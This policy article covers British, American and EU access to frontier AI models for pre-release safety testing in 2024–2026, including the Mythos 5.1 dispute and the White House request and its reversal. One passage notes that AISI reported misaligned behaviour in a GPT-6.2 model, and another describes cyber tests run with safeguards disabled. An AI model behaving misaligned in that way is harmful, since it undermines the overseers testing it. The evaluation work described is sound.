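On 1 April 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI. Their countries' AI safety institutes were to develop common methods, exchange staff and information, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

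The institutes soon went beyond this plan and tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together before release. Each ran its own tests in fields such as biology, hacking and software development, and they published the results jointly. This took more work than dividing the fields between them, but it let each institute compare its results with the other's.

A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but membership does not entitle them to see unreleased models. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which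 anyone could download.

British access continued into the summer of 2026. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 before its launch in June. In July, Anthropic included results from AISI's cyber ranges in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

### Mythos 5.1

That same month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, in a story ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the recipients themselves, through the cyber defence programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the White House did not approve companies' releases. But officials can influence who gets a model early without approving its launch. The government's 28 messages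 to developers about trusted partners, which it withheld from Protect Democracy, support CNBC's account.

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. The following week, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this a first for an Anthropic model. People quoted by the Financial Times said the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

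*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that officials had some say in who got access, but it did not explain why AISI had to wait.

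AISI could presumably have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two as configurations of one model with identical weights. But Fable 5.1's filters block many of the requests a hacking test depends on, so AISI would have learned more about the filters than about the model's underlying skill.

OpenAI did share its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with AISI that week. The Cabinet Office said that AISI had tested the model before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The article suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception.

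### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, says Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to Politico's or Bloomberg's questions.

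The administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model. That description is hard to check. AISI had tested Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra before they went on sale, which fits the official's account only if American agencies had finished testing each one first.

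Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reported that AISI would not get the new models, but neither company confirmed this.

There is a sensible security argument for an American head start. A model that can find flaws in software is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and each additional user is another possible source of a leak. But testers who work through a connection to the developer's servers have no copy of the weights to leak. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing the models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

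A head start for one government can also leave other testers with too little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and American agencies have sole access for the first 25. AISI would then have five days, enough for its light automated tests but not for serious red-teaming. If both governments began on the first day, AISI would have the full 30 days, and American officials could still pass urgent findings to defenders immediately.

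Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, withholding a model from AISI before launch prevents the better-equipped institute from looking for dangers while they can still be fixed.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious". The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain was losing early access because of its regulation of online speech, though the official who spoke to Politico gave a different reason.

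### The reversal and the releases since

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher, summarising The Telegraph, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could see again. The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind ever stopped sharing its models.

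The public learned of both the request and the reversal from newspapers, so the terms are uncertain. The White House may still expect American agencies to go first. AISI may also have lacked access for longer than the 17 days between the two reports, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access 40 days before The Telegraph's story.

The November releases support the report of a reversal. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Mowshowitz's review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), listed a section on AISI's testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists AISI's findings of misaligned behaviour in its contents. AISI could hardly have produced results so quickly without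 having the models before launch, but this does not show how long it had them.

On 1 December AISI published further tests of OpenAI's models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers did not deliberately plant a way to break in. Both Astra models solved it. AISI ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so it again had access that ordinary customers do not get.

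| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's access before launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes | Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Yes | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Financial Times report; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office and OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly no | Press reports that the companies did not confirm |
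| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Very probably | AISI section in the system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November (system card) | Very probably | AISI findings in the system card |

### What the EU has been able to examine

The EU got access to Mythos later than Britain did, and through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than the AI Office. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had launched the model three months earlier. ENISA did not yet have Mythos 5.1.

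The AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has not announced any pre-release tests of any version of Mythos or any other frontier model.

The Commission's power to demand access is tied to the EU market, because Article 2 of the AI Act applies the law to companies that put general-purpose models on that market, wherever they are based. The Commission may learn early about a model that a company plans to sell in Europe through the duty to notify, but the company could cite the Act's research exemption to resist a test before launch. If the company offers the model only to American customers, the Commission has very little legal basis for demanding access.

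Mythos 5.1 is a borderline case. At launch only American organisations could use it, but Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, was available for general use. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area, so the Commission can question a company within its reach. The Commission could argue that Fable and Mythos are one model, already on the EU market, and demand the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that it had never offered that version in Europe. The Commission could make its argument only once Fable 5.1 was on sale, which is too late for testing before release.

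Even then, an American order like the export controls of June could stop a company from admitting the Commission's experts, forcing it to choose between a European fine and American penalties. The company could try to avoid future demands by withdrawing the model from Europe, but then Europeans would lose the product and the AI Office would lose much of its power over the developer.

### One shared test or several national ones

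If American, British and European testers each spent 20 business days on a model, one after another, testing would delay its release by 12 weeks. Testing in parallel would cut the delay to four weeks, but the developer's engineers would have to support three teams at once.

A shared test would also give everyone the same result. Separate teams can get different scores from the same model because one has better tools or lets the model use more tokens, and a developer could then quote the most favorable one.

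But if governments rely on one shared test, any mistake in it affects them all. A government that relied entirely on a partner with a small token budget could badly underestimate a model's capabilities and would have no second result to check against.

Governments also have different concerns. The American order classifies models by their cyber capability alone, while the EU's Code also requires companies to assess harmful manipulation. A French tester might want to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in French. Some of the best American test questions on nuclear weapons are probably too secret to share with all 27 EU member states.

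Governments can save effort without relying on a single test. European and American medicines regulators accept many of each other's factory inspections but decide separately which drugs to approve. AI testers could likewise share software, routine tests and full results, and spend their time checking surprising findings and addressing national concerns. AISI's Inspect software already makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test.

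Such a division works only if the partners share their results and each has the model long enough to check them. The 2024 memorandum did not secure this for Britain. A new agreement could guarantee that AISI and CAISI both have the model for a minimum period before launch. Ten business days would be enough for AISI's standard tests, and American agencies could still start earlier.
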